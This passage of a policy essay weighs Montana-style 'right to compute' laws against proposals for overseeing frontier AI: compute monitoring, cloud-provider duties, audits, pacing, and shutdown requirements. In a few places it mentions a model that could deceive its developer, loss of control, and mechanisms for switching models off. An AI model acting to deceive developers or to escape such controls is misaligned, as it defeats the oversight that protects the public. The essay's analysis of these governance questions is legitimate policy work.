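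A model's output is easier to defend as speech because it often consists of sentences, but the first federal judge to face the question did not decide it. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the mother of a 14-year-old Florida boy who had died by suicide sued the company whose chatbot he had been talking to. The company asked the judge to dismiss the claims on First Amendment grounds. She accepted that it could assert its users' right to receive speech but was not ready, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. *The Listener's First Amendment* notes that the parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her order. It contrasts the case with *Walters*, in which the court applied ordinary defamation law as though a chatbot's output were a publisher's speech.

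Free-speech groups think the *Garcia* judge should have gone further. The Electronic Frontier Foundation argued that chatbot output can reflect the choices of the people who build and use the system, and that if that output were unprotected, the government could ban chatbots that criticise it. *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (Lyons, 2026) concludes that many outputs are protected. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argued the opposite in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). He said that nobody is communicating through a model when it produces text, because its developers neither choose the words nor know them in advance.

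Even if Salib is wrong, that would not be enough to establish a right to train models. EFF worries about a government that suppresses chatbots for their opinions, and courts would apply strict scrutiny to a law like that. But a limit on training compute applies whatever opinions a model expresses. A developer could argue that training is a necessary step in making speech, as filming is in making a documentary. A court might accept that, but it would then most likely apply intermediate scrutiny.

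Advocates of a right to own computers seldom use their best precedent, *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983). Minnesota taxed the paper and ink that publications consumed, exempting the first $100,000 worth each year. Only eleven publishers owed the tax in 1974, and the company that owned the Minneapolis *Star* and *Tribune* paid about two-thirds of the total. The Supreme Court struck down the tax because the state had singled out the press and, within the press, a few large papers. A compute threshold also falls on a few large companies, and a developer could argue that it needs chips as a newspaper needs paper and ink.

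The comparison is limited because the tax applied specifically to publications, while data-centre chips are also used to forecast weather and process payrolls. The *Bernstein* panel itself contrasted encryption licensing with building permits. A permit law can hurt a newspaper that wants a new printing plant, but it applies to everyone who builds, so a court will wait for evidence of misuse before intervening. Courts would probably treat data-centre permits the same way.

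The speech argument therefore supports a strong right to publish source code and to use a computer for reading and writing. It may eventually support a right to publish model weights. It gives little support to a right to own 10,000 chips or to run whatever one likes on them, and Montana's Act changes the law most for those activities.

### Free tools and punishable acts

The third argument, which does not depend on the Constitution, is that the law should restrict harmful acts and leave general-purpose tools alone. Such a tool has more uses than anyone can list, and nearly all of them are harmless. Most of the harmful ones, such as fraud and harassment, are already illegal. A rule against those acts burdens only the people who commit them, rather than everyone who uses the tool. Zolnikov told Clayton Murphy of the *Missoula Current* that he saw a problem in having so many laws on 21st-century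 technology, "because those are today's tools". ALEC Action's letter *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* (2026) made the same distinction between illegal conduct and the technology people use for it.

The Reason Foundation would extend the right to compute to the companies that make AI. Ohio's bill lists AI-generated content as a ground for regulation without specifying who creates the content. The Reason Foundation's *Ohio House Bill 392 would clarify the right to compute* (2025) objects that this could let the state punish the developer of a model instead of the person who misuses it.

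This approach has much to recommend it as a starting point. It's how the law treats kitchen knives, typewriters and spreadsheets, and it has let people build things that no official would have thought to approve. But Chinault's examples of general-purpose technologies are printing presses, engines and electricity, and only the printing press really supports his case. In 1852, after years of boiler explosions on American steamboats, Congress required inspectors to test boilers and license engineers and pilots. Manslaughter was already a crime, but legislators wanted fewer explosions, and prosecuting a captain after one was a poor way to prevent others. Electrical codes also impose safety requirements before any harm occurs.

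Advocates accept this reasoning in some cases. Barkley and Chinault, writing for the State Policy Network, say that lawmakers can require risk management and human override mechanisms where AI runs critical infrastructure, which would regulate a use of the tool before anyone has been hurt. So the real disagreement, which the slogan about conduct and tools doesn't settle, is about which activities are dangerous enough to regulate in advance and whether training a very capable model is one of them.

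Barkley and Chinault's main example of a violation is a family that needs special approval to run a home server or local AI system considered too powerful. They say California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, moved in that direction. They concede that its compute threshold was meant for only the largest developers, but object that it would have set a "permission slip precedent". That description is a little unfair, because the bill would have required those developers to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors, but not to get a state agency's approval before training.

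The worry about precedent still has some merit. A later legislature could lower a threshold with a one-line amendment, and ordinary users' machines get closer to a fixed threshold as chips improve. But home machines are far below the thresholds in current bills, and a legislature would have to choose to control home servers, over the objections of their owners.

Well before any of these laws, the science-fiction writer and digital-rights campaigner Cory Doctorow made a different argument against restricting computers. In *The Coming War on General Computation*, a talk to a hackers' conference in Berlin, Doctorow (2011) pointed out that a general-purpose computer can run any program that someone can write for it, and that nobody knows how to build one that runs every program except the forbidden ones. The closest substitute is an ordinary computer with hidden software that monitors what its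 owner does and refuses certain instructions, so a law against particular programs tends to become a demand for spyware.

His example was Sony's music division, which in 2005 sold millions of CDs that secretly installed software to stop people copying them. The software hid itself from the computer's owner, which let other people's malicious programs hide in the same place. Doctorow expected copyright to be only the first of many such fights, because more and more industries would find some program that threatened them. He did not claim that every program is harmless, and said in a passage that Hertling quotes that some "will even freak me out".

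This is a better argument than the comparison with engines, because it explains why a rule on computers might be worse than a rule on boilers. An inspector can test a boiler without watching what its owner does all day. The argument is strongest against a rule such as a ban on running a certain open-weight model at home, which officials could hardly enforce without inspecting people's computers. It is weaker against rules on training runs that occupy thousands of chips for a month, because a regulator can ask the company about those.

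Doctorow also objected mostly to private companies, and to the federal law that forbids breaking their digital locks. Montana's Act leaves intellectual property law unchanged and can't override federal law, so it wouldn't have helped Sony's customers. In a later talk, *The Coming Civil War Over General Purpose Computers*, Doctorow (2012) discussed who should have the final say over a computer. The owner is an easy answer for a laptop, but many people depend on machines that someone else owns, such as an employer's computer or a leased car. A right against the government doesn't settle whether the owner or the user should have the final say.

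### Rules that come early and stay

Chinault urges legislatures to act "before restrictions calcify". The reasoning is that legislators who regulate a new technology have to guess what it will do, and some of their guesses will be wrong. Once a rule exists, officials administer it, companies organise themselves around it, and few people have a reason to work to repeal it. A mistaken rule therefore lasts, whereas a legislature that waited too long can pass a law the next year, so it is safer to wait for evidence of harm.

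The best historical illustration is probably Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, which required someone to walk in front of every self-propelled road vehicle with a red flag. Parliament had heavy steam engines in mind, which frightened horses and broke up roads. It dropped the flag in 1878 but kept the walker, and when light motor cars arrived, the same rule applied to them until 1896. The American encryption rules are a more recent case. Bernstein first wrote to the State Department in June 1992, and the government substantially relaxed its controls only after more than seven years and several lawsuits.

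Neither Barkley nor Chinault offers figures on how often legislatures repeal early rules, and a few famous examples can't show what usually happens. Some of the rules they criticise were soon revoked or postponed. Barkley complains that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used arbitrary compute thresholds, but President Trump revoked it less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. An executive order is easier to undo than a statute, but Colorado's AI Act, which both also criticise, is a statute, and the state's legislature postponed it in 2025 before it took effect.

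The argument also assumes that waiting does little harm because a legislature can always act later, which is true of most harms from software but not of irreversible ones. And if early rules do become hard to change, right-to-compute laws will too. Montana's definition of computational resources includes forms that don't exist yet, so the state has made a general rule about machines its legislators can't foresee.

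Barkley disagrees with critics who call it premature to protect a technology we don't understand. He argues that the law creates no new right. The First Amendment protected speech before anyone had imagined the internet, and he says a right to compute likewise applies existing rights to new machines.

### Whether a statute adds anything

Critics of the statute make two opposite complaints. Some say it is redundant because the Constitution already protects whatever deserves protection. Others say it goes well beyond existing rights while claiming only to restate them.

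The cases support the second complaint. No court has held that Americans have a fundamental right to own or run computers in general. Existing law protects publishing source code and using a computer to speak, but it protects owning a warehouse full of chips only about as much as owning one full of other industrial equipment. A statute that applies strict scrutiny to restrictions on both publication and the warehouse adds little protection for publication and a great deal for the warehouse. Barkley can't easily claim both that the right already exists and that Montana's Act "filled a glaring gap".

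Barkley and Chinault answer the charge of redundancy by arguing that implicit rights often need to be stated clearly once a new technology becomes a target for regulation. A written law gives courts, agencies and later legislators a known starting point. Appleseed AI's *The Right to Compute* identifies a more specific benefit, which is that Montana has to justify restrictions with evidence, "not judicial imagination". The phrase "judicial imagination" fairly describes what rational-basis review permits, as *Lee Optical* showed.

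This reply is sound, but it gives up the claim that the law only affirms rights people already have. A legislature may properly grant more protection than the Constitution requires, as Congress did for religion. In *Employment Division v. Smith* (1990), the Supreme Court held that an ordinary law need not pass strict scrutiny just because it burdens someone's religious practice. Three years later, Congress restored the strict test by statute in the Religious Freedom Restoration Act. Supporters of a right to compute could likewise defend their laws as a deliberate decision to protect computing more than courts do, but they would then have to argue on the merits that computing deserves the extra protection.

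It is unclear how much certainty such a law provides. The religious freedom statute has produced three decades of litigation over what counts as a burden or a compelling interest, even though its text lets people use it as a claim or defence in court, whereas Montana's Act names no remedy. Supporters have noticed the gaps. Chinault suggested adding a section to New Hampshire's bill on how citizens and businesses can dispute a violation. The Reason Foundation's *New Hampshire House Bill 1124 would guarantee the “Right to Compute”* (2026) praised the bill for offering innovators a route to redress, but warned that a town could approve a data centre, change its mind after an election and call the building a nuisance. It proposed an amendment that would make towns raise nuisance objections before they approve a project.

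## The case for overseeing compute and frontier AI development

Supporters of a right to compute want the law to punish harmful acts and leave tools alone. Most people who want oversight of frontier AI would agree about ordinary harms, such as a forged invoice or a libel. But they think some harms from AI could be too large to compensate and impossible to reverse, so a court case afterwards would achieve very little. They want somebody outside the company developing the AI to check for those harms in advance.

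### Costs that fall on other people

A negative externality is harm that an activity causes to outsiders. If someone uses a developer's model to help make a biological weapon, nearly all the victims will be people who never did business with the developer. The usual legal remedy is liability. A company that expects to pay for all the damage it causes has a financial reason to take every precaution that costs less than the damage it prevents.

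Liability is a weaker deterrent when the damage could exceed the value of the company. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the developer can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is only $100 million. A precaution that halves the risk is worth $500 million to society and $50 million to the developer. If the precaution costs $200 million, the developer saves money by skipping it, even if the courts work perfectly. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap, but no insurer could pay a trillion dollars.

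Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, set out when liability is preferable to regulation, and when it isn't, in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability has the advantage when companies understand their risks better than a regulator does, and it's cheaper to run because courts act only after harm occurs. Regulation is better when companies couldn't pay for the harm or when victims are unlikely to sue. AI developers surely know more about their models than any agency does, which favours liability. But the possible size of the harm favours regulation, as does the difficulty of tracing it, since the victim of a computer worm may never learn which model wrote it.

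Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the largest AI developers, wants regulation as well as liability, and says that complying with the regulations should not protect a company from lawsuits. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Amodei on this and agrees that liability "cannot do the job on its own".

Competition adds to the problem because a developer that spends six months on extra safety tests may lose customers to one that doesn't. When the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, proposed a model bill in 2024, its director Jason Green-Lowe said that private AI companies "lack the right incentives to address this risk fully", as *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived* records. By one count, 1,171 employees of AI companies have also signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement which warns that every company and country is under intense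 pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the situation to a problem in game theory in which each side does better by pressing ahead regardless of what the other does, although both would be better off if both held back.

AI developers can find a risk acceptable when the public would refuse it. They have some reason to be careful, since a disaster could ruin the company and, in the worst case, kill its executives along with everyone else. But an executive bears only one person's share of that loss and may receive a very large share of the profits.

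Externalities can also be benefits. Sastry and colleagues expect markets for AI to produce large gains for consumers and third parties, and a regulator who delays a useful model doesn't bear the losses the delay causes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that his father died only a few years before a cure for his disease arrived.

Delay and haste can both cause losses that nobody can undo, but the case for oversight depends on the losses from haste being potentially much larger. If a model is held back for six months, people lose six months of its benefits. A pathogen or a self-copying program could go on doing damage long after everyone agreed that releasing it was a mistake. Supporters of oversight therefore reject the advice to wait for evidence of harm, because the first clear evidence might be a catastrophe. This reasoning would apply to any technology that could cause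 such harm, and whether AI could is a separate question about evidence.

### Why oversight would start before release

Most product regulation concerns sale and use. Sastry and colleagues expect AI regulation to cover these too, but argue that rules on deployment alone would miss the most severe risks. Running one copy of a finished model takes perhaps a few dozen chips, which a regulator would struggle to notice. Thieves could also steal an unpublished model and run it anywhere.

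The harm can also spread beyond the place where the model runs. One person using one copy of a model could design a new pathogen and send the design around the world. Sastry and colleagues add that a model can be dangerous while only its developer's staff are using it, perhaps more so than after release, because it may have access to the company's private code and its own weights.

If these points are right, a regulator needs to know about a powerful model while the developer is still building it, which requires something the regulator can monitor during development.

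### What makes compute easy to watch

Sastry and colleagues choose compute because they rate it high on four useful properties. They rate none of the other inputs (data, algorithms and skilled people) high on any of them.

Large AI training clusters are detectable because they use so much power. An Nvidia server with eight H100 chips draws 10.2 kilowatts. A cluster of 10,000 such chips, enough to perform 10^25 operations in about a month, draws about 13 megawatts before cooling, roughly as much as 10,000 American homes. A data centre that size needs permits and a large grid connection. A developer could still hide one underground or inside another industrial site, and people who can see a data centre can't tell from that alone what its machines are running.

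Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds one can stop other people from using it by disconnecting it. Nobody can do that with a published algorithm, as the US government found in the 1970s when it tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption method.

Compute is quantifiable. An inspector who counts chips and looks up their speed can estimate the largest training run those chips could complete in a given time, but can't make a similar calculation for a team of researchers.

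**Very few firms design and make the most advanced chips.** In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90 per cent of the contract market for making them. It depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips in early 2024, according to Sastry and colleagues. New competitors could change this, but they would need years and billions of dollars.

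### What a government could do with it

Sastry and colleagues group the possible uses of compute policy under three headings, which they call visibility, allocation and enforcement.

Visibility means knowing who is building what. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required developers to notify the government before a very large training run and to share the results of their safety tests. The paper also discusses an international register of AI chips, in which makers and resellers would record each transfer so that auditors could look for smuggled chips.

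Allocation means steering computing power towards some projects and away from others. A government could give cheap compute to researchers working on defences against cyberattacks or new diseases, so that the defences are ready before the models that make attacks easier. It could also use allocation to slow AI progress overall, which is far more contentious.

Control over compute offers ways to enforce rules on AI training. A cloud company might cut off a customer who trained a model illegally. More ambitious proposals would build limits into the hardware. One would restrict how fast chips can communicate, so that nobody could link enough of them for a huge training run. Another would require several parties to approve a risky run before the chips would carry it out.

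The paper's nineteen authors, five of whom listed OpenAI as an affiliation, disagree about which of these ideas are desirable. They warn that a badly designed scheme could threaten privacy, leak commercial secrets and concentrate power. They would limit the measures to high-end AI chips in data centres, and exclude small-scale AI computing and all computing unrelated to AI. They think applying the same controls to every chip would be much harder and would do too much harm to privacy and economic growth.

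That exclusion largely answers Barkley and Chinault's worry about a family needing permission to run a home server, at least for this version of compute oversight. It also leaves out some small specialised models that could be dangerous, which the authors say other policies would have to address. They would use compute controls only for risks that justify acting in advance and review the list of controlled hardware as technology changes.

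### Cloud companies as intermediaries

Many AI developers rent their chips, so the companies that own the data centres already know a good deal about who is training large models. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, propose giving these companies legal duties in four roles:

- As securers, they would help protect models from theft and large AI services from attack.
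- As record keepers, they would keep high-level information about which customers used how much computing power.
- As verifiers, they would check customers' identities and whether a customer had reported a training run that the law required it to report.
- As enforcers, they would refuse service to a customer without a required licence, or shut down a system that was spreading like a computer worm.

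Billing records contain much of the information a cloud provider needs to spot a large training run. If a start-up rents 10,000 H100 chips for 29 days, the provider can work out from the bill that the customer may have reached 10^25 operations, without looking at its code. Network traffic also helps show whether chips are training a model, because chips that answer customers' questions exchange data with the internet all day, while chips in a training run mostly read data stored nearby.

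Heim and colleagues admit that this method has limits. A provider can't currently tell what data went into a model, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, without looking at the customer's code and data. Customers might disguise a training run, and they say that how to prevent this still needs research. Customers could also move to a country with weaker rules, so several governments would need to adopt the scheme.

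A bigger difficulty is that some leading developers run their own data centres or have exclusive arrangements with the companies that do. Heim and colleagues would close the legal loophole by applying the duties to a company's internal computing as well. But a company keeping records on itself is a much weaker check than a cloud provider keeping records on a customer.

Governments have used private companies in this way before. Airlines verify passengers' identities and deny some of them boarding, and banks keep records and act against money laundering. The bank comparison should worry anyone who cares about privacy, since banks routinely keep records on customers whom nobody suspects of anything. Heim and colleagues would reduce this intrusion by covering only customers whose workloads cost tens of millions of dollars or more, nearly all of them companies.

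### From disclosure to a ban

People who favour oversight want quite different things, and a right-to-compute law would affect some of their proposals far more than others.

The mildest proposal is to require developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Anthropic backed such laws in California and New York in 2025 and in Illinois in early 2026. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, so detailed rules would probably have imposed costs while missing the real dangers. Supporters of the right to compute make much the same argument. Amodei now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding rules and considers disclosure alone inadequate.

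Audits would let outsiders check what developers disclose. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators from an independent organisation. They would have access much like an employee's and could see how the company trains its models as well as the finished products. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. OpenAI then made a similar commitment. According to Mowshowitz, neither company has given evaluators everything that "employee-like access" implies, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. He also doubts that tests and audits will matter much unless there are consequences when a model fails.

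Licensing provides that consequence, because a developer needs official approval to go ahead. Amodei proposed something close to licensing in June. An independent body would test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. As Amodei describes it, this is slightly weaker than a licence, since a developer may release a tested model unless officials object. He would limit the government's blocking power to those four risks and add protections against political favouritism.

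Federal officials have already used a similar power without such a law. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of another. These cases weaken the objection that approval before release is unthinkable in the United States. They also suggest that a statute with written limits might protect developers better than the current arrangement does.

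The *Pacing the Frontier* signatories instead ask for the ability to slow the whole industry down. Their statement asks the US government to support international work on the tools that a slowdown would need. It doesn't call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, defines pacing as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a set level of capability, and suggests that domestic rules might come before an international agreement. OpenAI was more tentative, saying in a response quoted in The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* that AI development might one day speed up so much that the world would need to pace it.

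In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation to pace frontier AI development. According to the summary in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, developers would have to assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally, and might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. They would also have to meet set safety standards before making their models more capable.

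A pause goes further by stopping advanced development until some condition is met. The Sanders and Casar bill includes both a pause and a ban on superintelligence. Amodei rejects a pause as neither feasible nor desirable, mainly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He also thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. Current models show some of those dangers, he says, so an extra year or two would now be useful. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that he combines this with restrictions on selling advanced chips to China.

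Some critics who want more oversight think Amodei's plan relies on tests that don't exist. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so approving models case by case could give companies official endorsement to continue dangerous work. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI agrees with many of Amodei's proposals but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. He says the only federal bill its lobbyists have supported would have restricted the government's power to block dangerous models. Common Dreams quotes all three.

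Of the proposals for overseeing AI, a cap on compute conflicts most directly with a right to own computers. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known advocates of stopping AI development, argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) for a limit so low that it would be illegal to keep nine of the most advanced chips of 2024 in a garage without international monitoring. Sastry and colleagues would not regulate so few chips. No member of Congress appears to have proposed a limit that low, but if the pause in the Sanders and Casar bill used the 10^25 threshold that Landes reports, it would act as a cap while it lasted.

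Some form of legislation has become more likely because Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, but the White House may still be unreceptive (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

### The answer to the claim of right

Someone who thinks computing is a fundamental right could accept the arguments above about chips and incentives and still object to the controls. Supporters of the controls usually answer that property and speech rights have never included a right to endanger other people.

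*Miller v. Schoene* (1928) is a good example for property because the trees did their owners no harm. Virginia's apple growers were losing fruit to cedar rust, a fungus that spreads from red cedars to apple trees. State law required landowners to cut down infected cedars near orchards, and the state entomologist ordered the Miller family to destroy many ornamental ones. The family could keep the wood and received $100 towards the cost of removal, but nothing for the lost value of the standing trees. The Supreme Court upheld the order.

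Limits on speech are narrower, but courts uphold some even under demanding review. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government forbid Americans to train designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful ways of resolving disputes. It accepted the government's judgment that such help could free a group's resources for violence, without requiring hard proof. A state regulating AI might get less deference, because the Court relied heavily on the federal government's role in national security and foreign affairs.

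These cases offer supporters of oversight only limited help. Cedar rust had already damaged orchards, and an inspector could find the fungus on a tree, whereas a compute threshold applies to developers who have not yet shown any sign of endangering anyone. *Holder* concerned help for organisations that the government had already named as terrorist groups. The principle that rights stop where danger to others begins supports a rule against dangerous uses quite directly, but it supports a rule on training only if building certain models is itself dangerous.

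Montana's Act allows restrictions on computing that serve a compelling interest. The two sides therefore disagree about how much danger justifies a restriction and how certain the government must be of that danger. Both often answer these questions by comparing AI with something more familiar.

### Aircraft, pathogens and explosives

Amodei's June essay compares frontier models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which are valuable but can kill many people if their makers design them badly. He would model regulation on the Federal Aviation Administration. Before a new airliner can carry passengers, its maker has to show the agency that the design meets detailed standards. The wing, for instance, must hold for at least three seconds under one and a half times the greatest load expected in service.

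The comparison with aircraft certification works well for incentives. An aircraft maker takes the profit while passengers and people on the ground take much of the risk, and testing can find a weak wing before it causes a crash. The comparison works less well for the tests themselves, because engineers understand what breaks a wing, but nobody has an equivalent calculation for whether a model will help with a bioweapon or deceive its developer. A certified aeroplane also stays much the same until somebody modifies it under further rules, while a customer can connect a model to new tools in an afternoon. Finally, Sastry and colleagues think a model might be dangerous before its release, unlike an aeroplane that is still in its hangar.

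Laboratory pathogens are closer to AI in that last respect. American laboratories that hold organisms on a federal list, such as the Ebola virus, must register with the government, and their staff must pass a security check before handling them. The rules cover possession because an accident can hurt people outside the laboratory. In 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer, died of smallpox after catching it at the University of Birmingham, where a laboratory in her building was studying the virus.

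Biologists know which pathogens belong on a restricted list, and very few people have a reason to own them. A frontier model, by contrast, has millions of users doing mostly harmless work, and its developer can't be sure what it will be able to do until it has been trained. Restricting every large model as tightly as Ebola would therefore burden useful activity far more than the pathogen rules do, and officials would have to decide in advance which training runs to restrict.

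Explosives show the problem of regulating general-purpose tools more clearly. Requiring a licence for dynamite inconveniences few people because dynamite has few uses. But the men who bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995, killing 168 people, made their explosive from ammonium nitrate, a common fertiliser. In 2007 Congress ordered the Department of Homeland Security to regulate its sale. The department proposed rules in 2011 and still hadn't finished them ten years later. Whatever the reasons for that delay, a rule on fertiliser affects farmers and shopkeepers whom a rule on dynamite does not, and a rule on all computers would affect nearly everyone.

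The Chemical Weapons Convention, which Sastry and colleagues cite as a precedent for controlling inputs, handles this problem better. Phosgene killed many soldiers in the First World War, and factories now use it to make plastics. The treaty allows phosgene for peaceful purposes, but governments must declare plants that make more than 30 tonnes a year, and international inspectors can visit the largest producers. A reporting rule for very large training runs would follow the same pattern, exempting small users and requiring nobody to ask permission.

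A second tonne of phosgene costs about as much to make as the first, whereas a trained AI model can be copied for almost nothing. A developer may need thousands of chips to train the model, but anyone who obtains the weights can run it on far fewer. A limit on large-scale computing therefore controls who can build the model first, but it controls who can use the model only while the weights stay secret. For this reason, Amodei's proposal includes strong security standards for weights, though these would not contain a model whose developer had chosen to publish it.

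## Which frontier safety rules the right would block

Montana's right-to-compute Act does not block any frontier safety law in force today. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed such laws, and Congress is considering several more, but the Act does not bind any of those governments. Applying its test to their rules means imagining that a Montana agency had adopted the same rule, or that the Montana Supreme Court had made the right to compute a constitutional right, so that it bound the legislature as well.

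A judge would then have to decide whether the rule restricts owning or using computing resources, whether it serves a compelling interest, and whether a milder rule would work as well. Nearly all the rules below aim to prevent mass casualties or damage on a similar scale, and a court would very probably consider that interest compelling. So the outcome depends mostly on how much a rule restricts and whether a milder one would work. No court has ruled on these questions, so the conclusions in this section are predictions.

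### Safety plans and incident reports

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. These developers must publish a short report with each new model and tell the state within 15 days about critical safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The state can fine them up to $1 million for a violation, but SB 53 gives no official the power to stop a model.

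New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same compute and revenue thresholds. It shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and makes large developers register with a new state office. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 also barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban.

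A Montana version of either law would probably survive a challenge under the Act. The Act lists "conditions" among the government actions it covers, and a developer could call the report a condition of release because it must be published no later than the model. But the developer can meet that condition without waiting for anyone's decision. The developer could also argue that requiring confidential reports would be less restrictive than requiring publication. The state would answer that outside researchers can't check a safety claim they aren't allowed to read, and that the law already lets companies remove trade secrets.

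The duty to follow a published framework comes closer to a real restriction. A company that promised not to release a model above some level of risk could face a fine for releasing one. But the company chooses what to promise, can promise very little, and can change the framework if it explains why. This makes the duty easy to defend under Montana's test but fairly weak as a safety measure.

### Audits and the FRONTIER Act

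Illinois's SB 315 adds outside audits starting in 2028. An audit is more intrusive than a published report because the company must open its records to someone it doesn't control.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would create a similar duty nationally. Their bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), divides developers into three tiers:

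- A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. It must publish a report with each new model and report critical incidents within 72 hours.
- A large frontier developer has also taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. It must publish and follow a safety framework, register with the Commerce Department and hire an independent auditor every year.
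- A very large frontier developer has taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. It must also retain a licensed "independent verification organization", which reports to the government at least every six months.

The yearly auditor checks whether a company did what it promised in its framework, while the verification organisation judges whether the framework is good enough. Under the bill, a framework is good enough if its precautions make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill doesn't explain how to weigh a new medicine against a small chance of a pandemic, so different organisations could reach very different conclusions about the same model.

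The FRONTIER Act's spending test covers some companies that the revenue test in California's SB 53 does not. A start-up with $100 million in yearly sales and several billion dollars from investors would avoid SB 53's heavier duties but not the FRONTIER Act's. But a company that did one training run above 10^26 operations for about $140 million, and spent little else, would only have to file the lowest tier's reports. Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, said in the announcement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office that the bill covers "only the handful of companies" building the most powerful models.

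These tiers would help a state defend a similar rule under Montana's test. The Act lists "tests" among its restrictions, and an audit costs money, but a developer can keep training and selling models during the audit. The state would need evidence that self-reporting isn't enough. It could fairly argue that a company's own documents can't show what the company left out.

The bill also lets officials raise the compute and money thresholds but not lower them, so only Congress could extend these duties to smaller developers. This partly answers Barkley and Chinault's worry about precedent.

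A court would probably uphold the registration requirement, which is less strict than its wording suggests. Under the bill, a large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without filing a statement of its ownership and contact details and paying a fee. Read literally, that is a ban with an exception, so Montana's test would apply to it. But the bill gives officials no stated power to reject a complete filing, and the penalty for not filing, $10,000 a day, is negligible for a company of that size.

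### Europe's lower threshold

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

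At the prices assumed earlier, a run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million in rented chips, so this threshold covers far more companies. That breadth would count against it under Montana's test. But a developer can argue that its model doesn't pose a systemic risk despite its size, an option SB 53's threshold doesn't offer. A rule with a low threshold and a real chance of exemption may fit the danger better than one with a high threshold and no exemptions. Montana's courts would probably accept the testing and reporting duties and judge orders to withdraw a model case by case.

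### Power to switch a model off

The mildest form of shutdown rule only requires a developer to be able to stop its own system. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, proposed this in the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), which he introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power at market cloud prices, but only if the company offers the system through a hosted service or something similar and earns at least $500 million a year from it. Personal, academic and non-commercial services are exempt.

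A threshold in dollars changes with the price of chips. At $2 per chip-hour, $100 million buys 50 million hours on an H100, or about 5,700 chip-years. Using the same assumption of 40 per cent utilisation as before:

5,700 chip-years × 1.26 × 10^22 operations per chip-year ≈ 7 × 10^25 operations

For $100 million, a developer could buy about 7 × 10^25 operations, slightly below the 10^26 threshold in most American bills. If the price of compute fell by half, the same amount would buy about 1.4 × 10^26, so the law would gradually stop covering models of a given size. The Department of Homeland Security would update the definition every year.

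The bill would require companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off individual users and shut the system down entirely. A developer that only publishes weights for download seems to fall outside the bill, because it doesn't run a hosted service. A developer that also runs a hosted service would be covered, but could switch off only its own copies.

The duty to maintain a shutdown mechanism would probably pass Montana's test, because the mechanism doesn't stop anyone from computing until someone uses it. Supporters of a right to compute also can't easily say the duty is foreign to their cause, because Zolnikov's original bill required a shutdown mechanism for AI systems that control critical infrastructure.

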